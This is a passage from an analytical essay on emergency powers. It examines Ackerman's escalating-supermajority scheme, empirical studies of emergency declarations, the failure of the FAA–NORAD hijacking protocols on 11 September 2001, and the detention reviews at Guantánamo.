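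Madison hoped to give power to people whose own interests would lead them to uphold the constitution. Levinson points out that this works only if those interests last and nobody can easily take the power away. He argues that institutions can become entrenched this way, and that bans on particular outcomes are probably weaker. That seems right as a general tendency. Many politicians have built careers around the Senate and would fight to keep it, but few people may defend a ban on detention without trial in the month after an attack.

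### Ackerman's emergency constitution

Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorist attacks, which he thought would frighten democracies without threatening to overthrow them. The government would have to reassure the public quickly, and the main danger was that its temporary measures would become permanent. He therefore proposed to let it detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires, but to make that power progressively harder to keep.

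Ackerman drew on ancient Rome, where the Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but a consul could not appoint himself. By his account, Rome named about ninety dictators in three centuries and none overstayed his term. Ackerman thought it would be foolish to replace an experienced leader in the middle of a modern crisis, so he looked for another way to make emergency power inconvenient for those who ask for it.

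Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive may declare an emergency only after an actual attack, because intelligence services can always report that one is likely. The declaration lapses within a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session, unless a majority of legislators approves it. Renewals then need 60%, 70%, and finally 80% of the votes, which Ackerman calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". In his law review article, the first approved period lasts two or three months. He sets every period at two months in a shorter version for The American Prospect, where he says he has no stake in the details.

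If the scheme had been law in 2001, and President Bush had declared an emergency on the day of the attacks, the two-month version would have run as follows. The last column assumes that all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote. The Senate would also have to approve.

| Deadline for the vote | Support needed | Emergency then lasts until | "No" votes that end it in the House |
|---|---|---|---|
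| 18 September 2001 | majority | 18 November 2001 | 218 |
| 18 November 2001 | 60% | 18 January 2002 | 175 |
| 18 January 2002 | 70% | 18 March 2002 | 131 |
| 18 March 2002 | 80% | 18 May 2002 | 88 |
| every two months afterwards | 80% | two months later | 88 |

Ackerman expects almost every legislator to vote yes in the first week, and he accepts this. Those who doubt the emergency can show they are tough then and change sides later, when the public is calmer and their votes count for more. A president who knows that each extension will need a larger majority also has a reason to use the powers sparingly.

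The votes would mean little if the government controlled what legislators knew. The opposition would therefore hold a majority on the oversight committees, and the governing party would pick each chair from three opposition candidates. The committees would see every document immediately, decide what to publish, and report to their colleagues before each renewal. This partly answers Posner's complaint that outsiders lack the secret information they need, since some of them would now have it. But the committee members would still be politicians, with their own reasons to embarrass the government or avoid looking soft.

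Some countries already had parts of this. In South Africa, a simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months, after which each extension needs 60%. Ackerman admired this but thought 60% too low, because the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency alone. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and a single extension of 60, after which the emergency must end regardless of circumstances. Ackerman considered this limit an invitation to break the law, and it is a good example of the rigidity that worried Elster. An 80% vote works like an override, because it lets the powers continue if the danger is obvious enough.

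To show what the scheme would have changed after 2001, Ackerman applies it to José Padilla, an American citizen whom the government held without charge in a military prison as an "enemy combatant". He thinks the emergency would have expired well before 2004, and that the government would then have had to charge Padilla or release him with compensation. The dates support a slightly stronger case than the one he makes. FBI agents arrested Padilla on 8 May 2002, so the government would have had the special power to detain him only if the 80% vote in March had extended the emergency.

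It is hard to say whether the emergency would have survived. The House had passed the Patriot Act in October by 357 votes to 66, an 84% majority that would have met even the highest threshold. Ackerman argues that opposition would grow, citing a scorecard on which 115 House members, more than the 88 needed, had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union in at least 80% of selected votes. But voting for civil liberties on an ordinary bill is easier than voting to end an emergency six months after the attacks.

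The scheme also has two gaps that matter more than the arithmetic. First, officials can detain people under other laws, and those powers would remain after the emergency lapsed. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, recalls that Attorney General John Ashcroft announced a campaign of preventive detention and promised to use every law in his power, including minor ones. Second, Ackerman saw no hope of amending the US Constitution, so he proposed an ordinary statute. A later Congress could repeal it, including the 80% rule, by a simple majority with the president's signature. The statute might restrain a president who acted alone, but it would be much weaker if the president and Congress both panicked.

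By comparison, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which is the current US law, lets the president declare an emergency alone and renew it every year by publishing a notice. The Act requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, but Ackerman found that neither had ever done so. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature to end an emergency or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override, 248 to 181, fell short of two thirds. A president can therefore continue an emergency with the support of just over a third of one chamber, while Ackerman would eventually require four fifths of both.

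### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) examines whether stronger emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt chose natural disasters because governments do not cause events such as earthquakes in order to declare an emergency. Their data cover 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each of the 1,511 observations is a country in a year when a disaster affected at least one citizen in a thousand.

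They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers that a declaration brings, namely whether the government may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press. A separate score measured how easily it could make the declaration. They then estimated an equation of the form

ln(*deaths*) = 0.807 × *powers* + other factors,

where the other factors include the number of people affected, population, income, region and form of government. Since *e* to the power 0.807 is about 2.24, a country with the maximum score would have roughly 2.2 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar country with a score of zero. The standard error is 0.296, so the plausible range runs from about 1.25 times to 4 times. A difference of a third of the scale corresponds to about 31% more deaths. The power to suspend rights had the clearest association of the three, and the ease of declaring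 an emergency had no clear one.

Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as cause and effect, and suspect that governments use the powers for purposes other than relief. I doubt the data are strong enough to support that interpretation.

Countries do not get their constitutions at random, even though earthquakes may strike at random. Constitutions also rarely change, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing countries. A country whose leaders gave themselves wide powers may also have worse hospitals, or building inspectors who take bribes. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that disaster-prone countries do not write more permissive constitutions, but this rules out only one of the possible explanations.

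They also found no significant difference between cases where the government declared an emergency and cases where it did not. If using the emergency powers caused the deaths, the effect should appear mainly where governments had declared an emergency, because the powers become available only then. The estimates for those cases are imprecise, though, and some governments may act as if they had declared an emergency without doing so. Finally, many earthquake victims die within minutes, before any official could use or misuse the powers.

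The study is therefore weak evidence that emergency powers cause deaths, and somewhat better evidence that they don't save many lives. If they did, the study would miss the benefit only if countries with wide powers also had a large disadvantage that it did not account for.

### The pandemic

When COVID-19 spread, almost every government had to decide at about the same time whether to declare a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency by early May 2020. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2020), a website on constitutional law, found that governments were more likely to declare one if their constitution gave them more power for doing so. They also declared sooner and with far fewer confirmed cases. This pattern is what one would expect if the extra power was part of the reason for declaring, though some of these governments may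 just have been cautious.

*The Bound Executive* (2021), by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, is the best-known comparative study of oversight in the pandemic. They surveyed more than a hundred countries and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often did constrain the executive. This is evidence against the claim that checks vanish in an emergency, but it does not show that governments that faced more checks handled the virus better. Seraphine Maerz and colleagues (2020) compared countries' violations of democratic standards with their public-health results and found no sign that the violations saved lives. However, their study was done early in the pandemic, and governments that censor the press may also undercount deaths.

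South Africa's constitution requires larger parliamentary majorities for repeated extensions of a state of emergency, a design Ackerman admired, but the government did not declare one during the Covid-19 pandemic. It instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote in parliament, and it kept them in place for about two years. Bjørnskov and Voigt find more generally that governments treat states of emergency and executive decrees as substitutes, so a strict rule for one kind of power may push a government towards another.

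Governments also break the rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful, because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers or stayed past the time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. This casts some doubt on Voigt's advice to require the consent of many bodies, since some governments will act without approval if it is hard to get.

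The pattern changed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was better. The reason is unclear. Perhaps governments that people trust can bend a rule with less fear of the consequences, or perhaps lawyers in such countries are better at spotting a breach. A good general record of obeying the law did not guarantee that a government would obey its emergency rules.

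### What Congress did in 2001 and 2008

Posner and Vermeule think the search for better rules is largely futile. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) compares the responses to September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008. A week after the attacks, Congress authorised the president to use "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and the Patriot Act followed in October. In September 2008, as large financial firms failed, the Treasury asked for some $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with very wide discretion over how to spend it. Congress agreed within weeks. Posner and Vermeule conclude that legislators in a modern crisis can only "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best", because they know too little and face too much pressure.

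They are right about the pattern, and Congress is unlikely to take its time deliberating in the first weeks of a crisis. But the pattern may not show that limits set in advance fail.

To show that constitutional limits fail in a crisis, one would need a case where officials overrode a limit. In 2008 the Treasury needed a law to spend $700 billion, and that limit held. The House rejected the plan on 29 September, and the administration had to come back with another. Posner and Vermeule report that Congress pushed back substantially against the president's first proposals in 2001, and that the 2008 Act added oversight, though they question how much the oversight was worth. A legislature that delegates power by statute is using the constitution's procedure. Neither crisis could test a rule like Ackerman's, because no such rule existed. Ackerman also expects Congress to approve the president's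 requests in the first week, so the early votes fit his theory as well as theirs.

The better evidence for Posner and Vermeule's view is that Congress ignored the National Emergencies Act, a limit set in advance, for decades.

The House's rejection of the bailout bill in 2008 can support either side. Share prices fell sharply that day, and the House reversed itself by the end of the week. Posner and Vermeule could say that this proves Congress had no real choice. A supporter of checks could say that a few days' delay produced a better law. But during the delay Congress also added largely unrelated tax breaks to win votes. Ackerman's rising thresholds would give small groups of legislators many more chances to demand such favours.

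The Treasury's actions after the Act support the case for discretion. Within two weeks, it put aside its plan to buy mortgage assets and began buying shares in banks, which strengthened them more directly. It could do so because Congress had written the law broadly. A statute that permitted only the original plan would have prevented the change.

Posner and Vermeule also noticed that the Bush administration claimed much less power in 2008 than in 2001, which they put down mainly to its loss of popularity and credibility. If so, political checks do work on a president whom people have stopped trusting, and it makes sense to schedule the hard votes for later, when people may have lost that trust.

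The 2008 Act included a weak later check. It released the money in stages, and Congress could stop the last $350 billion only by passing a resolution against it. The Senate rejected such a resolution in January 2009 by 52 votes to 42. With the same votes, a rule that required 60% support to continue would have cut off the money. Cutting it off might have been a serious mistake, because in the same week the government had to promise Bank of America another $20 billion.

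## The hijacking protocols on the morning of 11 September 2001

The hijacking protocol is the best support for Posner's claim that protocols were worthless on 11 September 2001. Officials had followed much the same procedure since the 1960s, and it failed almost completely that morning. The fullest account is *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 2004 report by the 9/11 Commission, an independent body created by Congress.

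### The procedure before the attacks

The protocols divided the response to a hijacking between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command that defended the airspace. A pilot whose aircraft had been taken over would tell the controller by radio, or would set the transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, to the code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up through management to FAA headquarters in Washington. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters, the command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would go down NORAD's chain of command to an air base. The fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and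 report what it did, but would not intercept it.

Crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator in 2001, said at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that the aim was to get the aircraft on the ground and start negotiating. He had seen dozens of hijackings in thirty years at the agency, and this approach had worked. In 1993, for example, a man forced a Lufthansa jet to fly to New York, and the hijacking ended after eleven hours without injury.

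The people who wrote the procedure therefore had plenty of experience, but only with one kind of hijacking. They assumed that controllers could easily identify the aircraft, that there would be time to pass requests up the chain and that the hijackers wanted to land. Airport security had a similar weakness. A computer system picked out eight of the nineteen hijackers for extra attention that morning, and a check-in agent picked out two more. Airline staff responded only by holding these men's checked bags until the men had boarded, which is a sensible precaution against a bomber who plans to stay behind.

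### How much warning the military had

The times below are the Commission's.

| Flight | Hijackers attack | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | Military hears of it | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center | none |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:21 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:37, Pentagon | none |
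| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | none |

The aircraft were hard to identify because the hijackers switched off the transponders on three and changed the code on the fourth. Controllers can still follow an aircraft on primary radar when its transponder is off, but they see only a moving object, without a name or an altitude. American 77 vanished even from primary radar for eight minutes, partly because of how the software processed the signals. The controller in Indianapolis, who knew nothing about the events in New York, thought it had crashed, and his centre asked the air force to look for a crashed aircraft. By the time American 77 reappeared on the screens, anyone still looking for it was looking west, along its planned route. It flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes before controllers at Dulles airport noticed it.

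The chain of command was too slow for the time available. At about 8:55 a manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking to the regional managers, who were discussing the first one and refused to be disturbed. United 175 hit the South Tower eight minutes later.

The hijackers also did not want to land, so an escort five miles behind them would have been useless. NORAD's planners had imagined terrorists using aircraft as weapons and had held exercises on it, but they assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it. Belger conceded at the hearing that, as far as he knew, the FAA had never tested its hijacking protocol against intelligence about what terrorists might do.

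Some of the failure occurred because people skipped steps that still made sense. FAA headquarters knew about United 93 at 9:34 but never asked the military for help. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anybody had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national Command Center in Virginia told them that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters about it and was told that "everybody just left the room". Commission staff later struggled to find two witnesses who named the same person as that day's hijack coordinator, although an FAA official insisted that field managers trained on the procedures every year. The same protocol would probably have worked somewhat better if people had rehearsed it well.

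The military got its only useful warning, nine minutes' notice of American 11, because managers in Boston broke the rule and telephoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly instead of going through the chain of command. The sector's commander asked his superior for permission to launch fighters, and the superior told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later".

Improvising did not always work, however. At 9:21 Boston passed on a mistaken report that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. NORAD sent up fighters from Langley, in Virginia, to intercept it. They flew east over the ocean instead of north, partly because of a standard flight plan meant to get jets clear of the area quickly. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

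### The order to land every aircraft

At 9:42 the Command Center learned from the news that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. The National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) calls this the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace.

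Sliney was not following a protocol when he gave the landing order, so it counts in favour of discretion. But he did not act like the lone decision-maker whom Yoo would praise two weeks later. Sliney testified that the order came from the advice of the supervisors and specialists around him, and a participant interviewed by Deseret News (2025) also remembered a shared decision, which Sliney issued for the group. The order also built on routine. Controllers often hold departures at particular airports, and Boston and New York had done so that morning. At 9:25 the Command Center extended the hold to the whole country while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. Sliney described this as a familiar measure applied on a larger scale. Thousands of controllers and pilots could then carry out the landing order because landing aircraft was their daily work.

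The order's effect is less clear. The hijackers had already seized all four aircraft, and nobody has shown that the order stopped a fifth attack. In *Scott Hubbard Shares his 9/11 Reflections*, Hubbard, who worked at the Command Center, recalls that the order seemed right at the time but says a nationwide shutdown should never happen again. The order was still reasonable, because Sliney had reports of other suspicious aircraft and could not tell which were false.

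Warning pilots would have been much simpler and might have mattered more. At 9:07 Boston asked the Command Center to tell aircraft in flight to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center did so. Some FAA officials said afterwards that warning pilots was the airlines' job. At 9:19 Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began on his own initiative to warn his sixteen flights, one after another. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. The puzzled captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later.

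### The order to shoot

Before 2001, military officers understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order them to shoot down an airliner. Vice President Dick Cheney reached the shelter under the White House shortly before 10:00. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told him that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed at once, and agreed again when the aide returned and said the aircraft was 60 miles away. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service was relying on its projected path.

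Cheney said he was acting on a decision that President Bush had made in an earlier call. Philip Zelikow (2004), the Commission's executive director, recorded both men telling the Commission that Bush had given the authority, and Cheney saying that this happened before 10:00, in *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States*, notes that the government declassified in 2022. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of such a call. But the Commission found no document confirming the call, and people taking notes near Cheney did not record it. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had heard no earlier discussion of the subject, so he suggested that Cheney check with the president. Cheney had time to do so, in a two-minute call at 10:18.

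The shootdown order reached NORAD's northeastern sector at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to the pilots under NORAD's command because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' instructions were still to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had "already taken a couple of aircraft out".

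Meanwhile, a separate group of fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, at the request of the Secret Service and outside the military chain of command. From 10:42 their pilots flew "weapons free", which meant that the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot, so two sets of armed jets were circling the capital under different rules. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters.

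Cheney decided very quickly, but finding out what was happening and getting the order to pilots took far longer. At about 10:30 he authorised the military to engage another aircraft, reportedly five to ten miles away. It turned out to be a medical helicopter, so the slowness of the system may have been fortunate.

NORAD later maintained that it would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not. The Commission doubted this. The aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, but the authority to shoot did not arrive until 10:31.

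### Flight 93 and Elaine Scarry's argument

United 93 left Newark more than 25 minutes late. By the time the hijackers attacked, both towers were burning, and passengers who phoned home learned that the hijackers probably meant to crash their plane too. At 9:57 a group of passengers rushed the cockpit. The hijackers rolled and pitched the aircraft to throw them off their feet. They then flew it into the ground about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington, apparently seconds before they would have lost control of it to the passengers.

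A year later the literary scholar Elaine Scarry used that morning's events to argue that speed is no reason to concentrate authority, and that the country should return to shared decisions about war. For fifty years, she wrote, American presidents had bypassed Congress's power to declare war, arguing that modern weapons leave no time to consult anyone. Yet the centralised defence failed to protect even the Pentagon, while in about 23 minutes the passengers of United 93 worked out where the hijackers were, checked the news from New York with several people on the ground, discussed what to do, voted and acted. Scarry thinks they could act quickly because they saw the threat directly and had independent sources of information. They were also risking their own lives, so they needed nobody's permission.

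The evidence for the vote is thin. The 9/11 Commission relied mainly on FBI interviews with people who had received calls, and it attributes the vote to a single call. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘We’re Going to Rush the Hijackers’*, written that week, Jeremy Glick tells his wife "We decided", and Tom Burnett tells his wife that a group had talked it over. A student newspaper's version of the same story, The Daily Cardinal's *Relatives relate story of victims' final minutes on hijacked jetliner* (2001), says Burnett's group "had voted". Glick's wife said in ABC News' *Wives of Passengers on Flight 93* (2001) that he and "a few other passengers" took a vote. There probably was a vote, but nobody knows how many of the 33 passengers took part or whether anyone objected. Scarry's picture of a small legislative assembly goes well beyond this evidence. There is much better evidence that passengers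 shared news and agreed on a plan, since five calls mentioned the World Trade Center and five described the intention to revolt.

Scarry also overstates how much time the military had. She wrote before the Commission reported and put the Pentagon strike at 9:45, about seven minutes late. Her longest interval, 81 minutes, starts at 8:24, when a hijacker on American 11 said "we have some planes". But the controller could not make out those words, and Boston confirmed them only at 9:05. She also claims that "the military" knew for 55 minutes that American 77 might be in hijackers' hands, but it learned that the aircraft was missing only three or four minutes before the impact. These corrections make the military look better, but not the centralised system as a whole, because other people in government had the information and failed to pass it on.

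Scarry's critics mainly questioned how far one aircraft could support so broad a conclusion. Paul Kahn, in *Democracy Won't Help*, pointed out that nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or when anthrax arrived in the mail. Charles Knight objected that both aircraft crashed and killed everyone on board, so United 93 was a success only if success means stopping the hijackers' mission. That seems a fair definition, given what the hijackers planned to hit. Scarry answered the first objection by saying that one day of evidence is better than none, and she added the example of the passengers and crew who overpowered a man with explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami in December 2001.

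However, she compares only two of the four aircraft. A passenger on United 175 told his mother that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, and the aircraft hit the tower a few minutes later. Passengers in the main cabin of American 11 thought there was a medical emergency in first class. On American 77, one passenger learned of the earlier crashes from her husband, but there is no sign that the news spread. So the passengers succeeded on one flight out of four, where a delay at Newark had given them time to find out what was happening.

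The revolt on United 93 stopped one plane, while the fighters stopped none, and it refutes the claim that urgent decisions always need a single person at the top. It is much weaker evidence that Congress could make such decisions, because its members would have had to rely on officials for news of the attack and would mostly have been deciding about other people's lives. The revolt does not support rules in general either, since, as Commissioner Jamie Gorelick observed at the hearing, the passengers and crew threw the hijacking protocol "out the window in real time".

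### Would a different rule have helped?

The protocols told crews to cooperate with hijackers and fighter pilots to follow at a distance. These fixed instructions were badly suited to the situation that morning, which was both new and urgent. But much of the protocol was already a second-order rule, because it set out who had to ask whom before fighters could take off, and it did harm that morning by causing delay.

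A better second-order rule would have required every FAA centre to telephone NORAD directly as soon as it suspected a hijacking. Going by the times in the table, the military would then have had about 21 minutes' warning of American 11, 8 of United 175, 16 of American 77 and 29 of United 93. Officials could have written this rule without foreseeing suicide hijackings, because they only had to expect that air traffic controllers would learn things the air force needed to know.

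Eight more minutes of warning would probably not have saved the South Tower. The first fighters took seven minutes to get airborne after the order to launch, and they could have done little without a location or permission to fire. The extra time would have helped most with United 93, but a second rule letting any centre warn all pilots at once might have helped more, since Boston asked for such a warning 21 minutes before the hijackers attacked. A false alarm under that rule would also do little harm, because pilots would only be locking a door.

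After the attacks, the FAA installed direct lines to NORAD and a network that keeps the agencies in contact around the clock. Belger called this the most important improvement. But in 2004, an unidentified aircraft approached New York. When NORAD asked Sliney whether he was requesting fighters, he did not know whether he had the authority to request them. Officials took several minutes to agree that he did, and by then the aircraft, which was on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

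## Detention and interrogation after 11 September

The officials who dealt with prisoners after 11 September had weeks, and in most cases years, to make decisions, while air traffic controllers and fighter pilots had only minutes to act on the day. Whatever was new about the attacks, armies had been capturing people of uncertain identity for centuries, and the officials had two rule-books from earlier wars, one on deciding whom to hold and one on questioning them. The Bush administration set both aside in 2002.

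### The hearings the army had planned

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 protects prisoners of war. Under Article 5, if there is any doubt whether a captive who has fought qualifies for that protection, the captor must treat him as a prisoner of war until a "competent tribunal" has decided his status.

American forces had turned this sentence into a routine. U.S. Central Command, which would run the war in Afghanistan, included a form for appointing a tribunal in its *Regulation 27-13*. The U.S. Army's *Enemy Prisoners of War, Retained Personnel, Civilian Internees and Other Detainees* (1997), which also bound the other services, had a section on tribunals. Three officers heard the captive and any witnesses they could reasonably reach, then decided on the balance of the evidence. They could find that he was a prisoner of war, a civilian the army needed to hold for security reasons, or an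 innocent civilian it should send home at once. The procedure was a second-order rule of the kind Holmes recommends.

In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces took custody of about 70,000 Iraqi prisoners, most of them plainly soldiers. Officers held 1,196 hearings for the doubtful cases and classed 310 captives as prisoners of war. They classed the other 886, almost three quarters, as displaced civilians, whom the army then treated as refugees. In its *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the U.S. Department of Defense concluded that obeying the law of war had not made it harder to plan or carry out operations. It quoted General Colin Powell, then the country's senior military officer, who called the law "invaluable in the decision-making process". The department was judging its own conduct after a quick victory, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how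 useful its lawyers had been.

The military planned similar hearings for captives in Afghanistan, but according to Holmes, the administration cancelled them in early 2002. *Treatment of "Battlefield Detainees" in the War on Terrorism*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report, sets out the reasoning. President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not cover al-Qaeda, because it was not a state. He decided that they did cover the Taliban, but the administration held that Taliban fighters did not meet the criteria for prisoner-of-war status. The armed forces were to treat all detainees humanely and follow the principles of Geneva "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity". This replaced a rule with a standard and left the executive to decide whether it had met that standard.

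The administration maintained that this was consistent with Article 5 because a tribunal is necessary only where there is doubt, and the president had left none. David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, reportedly argued that once the president had determined the status of the whole group, no question of individual guilt or innocence remained. Article 5 does not specify whose doubt counts, and the administration exploited this gap. But its argument conflated whether members of al-Qaeda qualify as prisoners of war with whether a particular man is a member. A president can perhaps decide the first question without meeting any of the detainees, but not the second.

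Holmes treats the cancelled hearings as a test of innocence, which goes slightly beyond the text of Article 5. The article concerns people who have committed "a belligerent act", and U.S. Central Command used the same words to define a person whose status is in doubt. Read literally, neither the article nor the definition covers a farmer who never fought. In practice, officers have to question people to tell farmers from fighters, which is how the tribunals of 1991 cleared so many people.

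### Bounties and the men at Guantánamo

From January 2002 the United States sent captives to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. It had captured few of them itself, but had paid generous bounties to its Afghan allies in the Northern Alliance and to Pakistani border guards for people they identified as terrorists. Pakistan's president at the time, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that his country had handed over 369 people and earned millions of dollars.

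The people selling captives knew far more about them than the buyers did, and they earned nothing by admitting that a man was merely a stranger with an unfamiliar accent. Holmes says that more informants with hidden agendas come forward once they learn that nobody will check their stories. He suspects that honest people become less willing to come forward, because a neighbour they report by mistake might disappear for years. Courts let the accused question the accuser partly because they have long experience of paid and spiteful witnesses.

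The army screened its captives, but informally. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2002 that interrogators in Afghanistan had judged at least 59 of the men at Guantánamo to be of no intelligence value before the army sent them there. So the military had some of the information it needed, but it had no body that was required to decide each man's case and could order his release.

The best-known description of the prisoners is *A Profile of 517 Detainees*, published in 2006 by Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University. Denbeaux represented two detainees, but the study used the Pentagon's unclassified summaries of the evidence. Where the summaries identified the captor, American forces had seized 5% of the men, and Pakistan or the Northern Alliance had handed over 86%. The Pentagon accused 45% of the detainees of committing a hostile act against the United States or its allies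 and described 8% as al-Qaeda fighters.

A year later the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reviewed nearly the same documents for the Pentagon and found that 73% of the men were a "demonstrated threat". The two studies differ mainly in what they counted. West Point could count a man as a demonstrated threat because he had stayed at a training camp, even if he had never fought anyone. Neither study could establish whether the allegations were true. Holmes writes that the government filled Guantánamo with "stunt doubles" and so wasted its few skilled interrogators on people who knew nothing, though he admits that he is exaggerating. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that the government did not know how many of its prisoners mattered and had given up the usual means of finding out.

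### Four rounds of review

In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled in *Rasul v. Bush* that federal courts could hear challenges from detainees at Guantánamo. On the same day, in a case about an American citizen, the leading opinion suggested that hearings like the army's existing tribunals might be enough to justify detention. Nine days later the Pentagon created Combatant Status Review Tribunals, each with three officers, as in 1991. But most of the detainees had by then been in custody for two years or more, far from any witness. They had no lawyer and could not see the classified evidence. The officers had to presume that the government's evidence was genuine and accurate.

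The table compares these tribunals with the 1991 hearings and two later kinds of review. The figures for the military reviews at Guantánamo come from the Congressional Research Service, and those for the judges come from a 2012 study by the Seton Hall group.

| Review | Cases | Decided in the captive's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 hearings, 1991 | 1,196 | 886 (74%) classed as displaced civilians |
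| Status tribunals at Guantánamo, from 2004 | 558 | 38 (7%) not enemy combatants |
| First annual review boards at Guantánamo | 463 | 134 (29%) cleared for release or transfer |
| Federal judges, 2008 to mid-2010 | 34 | 20 (59%) unlawfully held |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. In 1991 only doubtful cases reached a hearing, and the annual boards asked whether a man was still dangerous, not whether the army had been right to hold him. The second and fourth rows are more comparable. Review tribunals had confirmed the men in those 34 cases as enemy combatants, and judges then found that, for more than half of them, the government could not justify the detention. The government had released hundreds of others by then, so the cases it still chose to defend should have been among its stronger ones.

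Stephen Abraham, a reserve lieutenant colonel and lawyer who worked on the tribunals, gave a reason for the difference. He swore in 2007 that the tribunals had often relied on vague and generic material. His own panel found no credible evidence against a Libyan detainee. Its superiors told it to reopen the hearing, and when it reached the same conclusion, a second panel reversed the result.

In 2005 and 2006, Congress passed laws to stop federal courts from hearing the detainees' petitions for *habeas corpus*, the procedure by which a prisoner makes the government justify his detention to a judge. This counts against relying on outside checks, because Congress was supposed to restrain the president but tried to remove the courts' check on him. In June 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the detainees had a constitutional right to habeas corpus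 and that the 2006 law had taken it away unlawfully.

### What happens when an outsider asks why

Holmes thinks a duty to give reasons works partly because investigators anticipate it. An investigator who expects a sceptical stranger to ask how he knows something will check it first and drop what he cannot support. He has less reason to take care if he expects a closed proceeding. He then needs secrecy to hide his poor work as well as to protect his sources, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves. Holmes predicts that a government that no longer has to give plausible reasons will fairly soon stop having them. He suggests that the United States treated similar terrorist suspects so differently, sending some to ordinary courts and others to military prisons, because nobody had to explain the pattern.

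The detention of Lakhdar Boumediene, the man named in the Supreme Court case, fits this account closely. Bosnian police arrested him and five other Algerians in October 2001 on suspicion of plotting to bomb the American embassy in Sarajevo. A Bosnian court ordered their release for lack of evidence, but Bosnia handed them to the United States. President Bush mentioned the plot in his State of the Union address in January 2002. In October 2008, shortly before it would have had to prove the plot to a judge, the government withdrew the allegation and argued instead that the men had planned to travel to Afghanistan to fight. For five of the six, the only evidence was a classified document from a single unnamed source, whose reliability the judge, Richard Leon, could not assess. Leon, a Bush appointee, ordered the release of those five, who had been in prison for seven years.

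In *Parhat v. Gates*, also in 2008, a federal appeals court considered the case of Huzaifa Parhat, a member of China's Uighur minority. The Pentagon relied on intelligence reports that described things as having "reportedly" happened, without identifying who had reported them. When its lawyers pointed out that the same claims appeared in several documents, the court replied, quoting Lewis Carroll, that saying something three times does not make it true. Parhat argued that some of the claims came from the Chinese government, which had its own quarrel with the Uighurs. Holmes cites the case as an example of Chinese intelligence deliberately misleading American officials. The court did not go that far. It found Parhat's argument credible, but ruled for him because nobody could assess the evidence.

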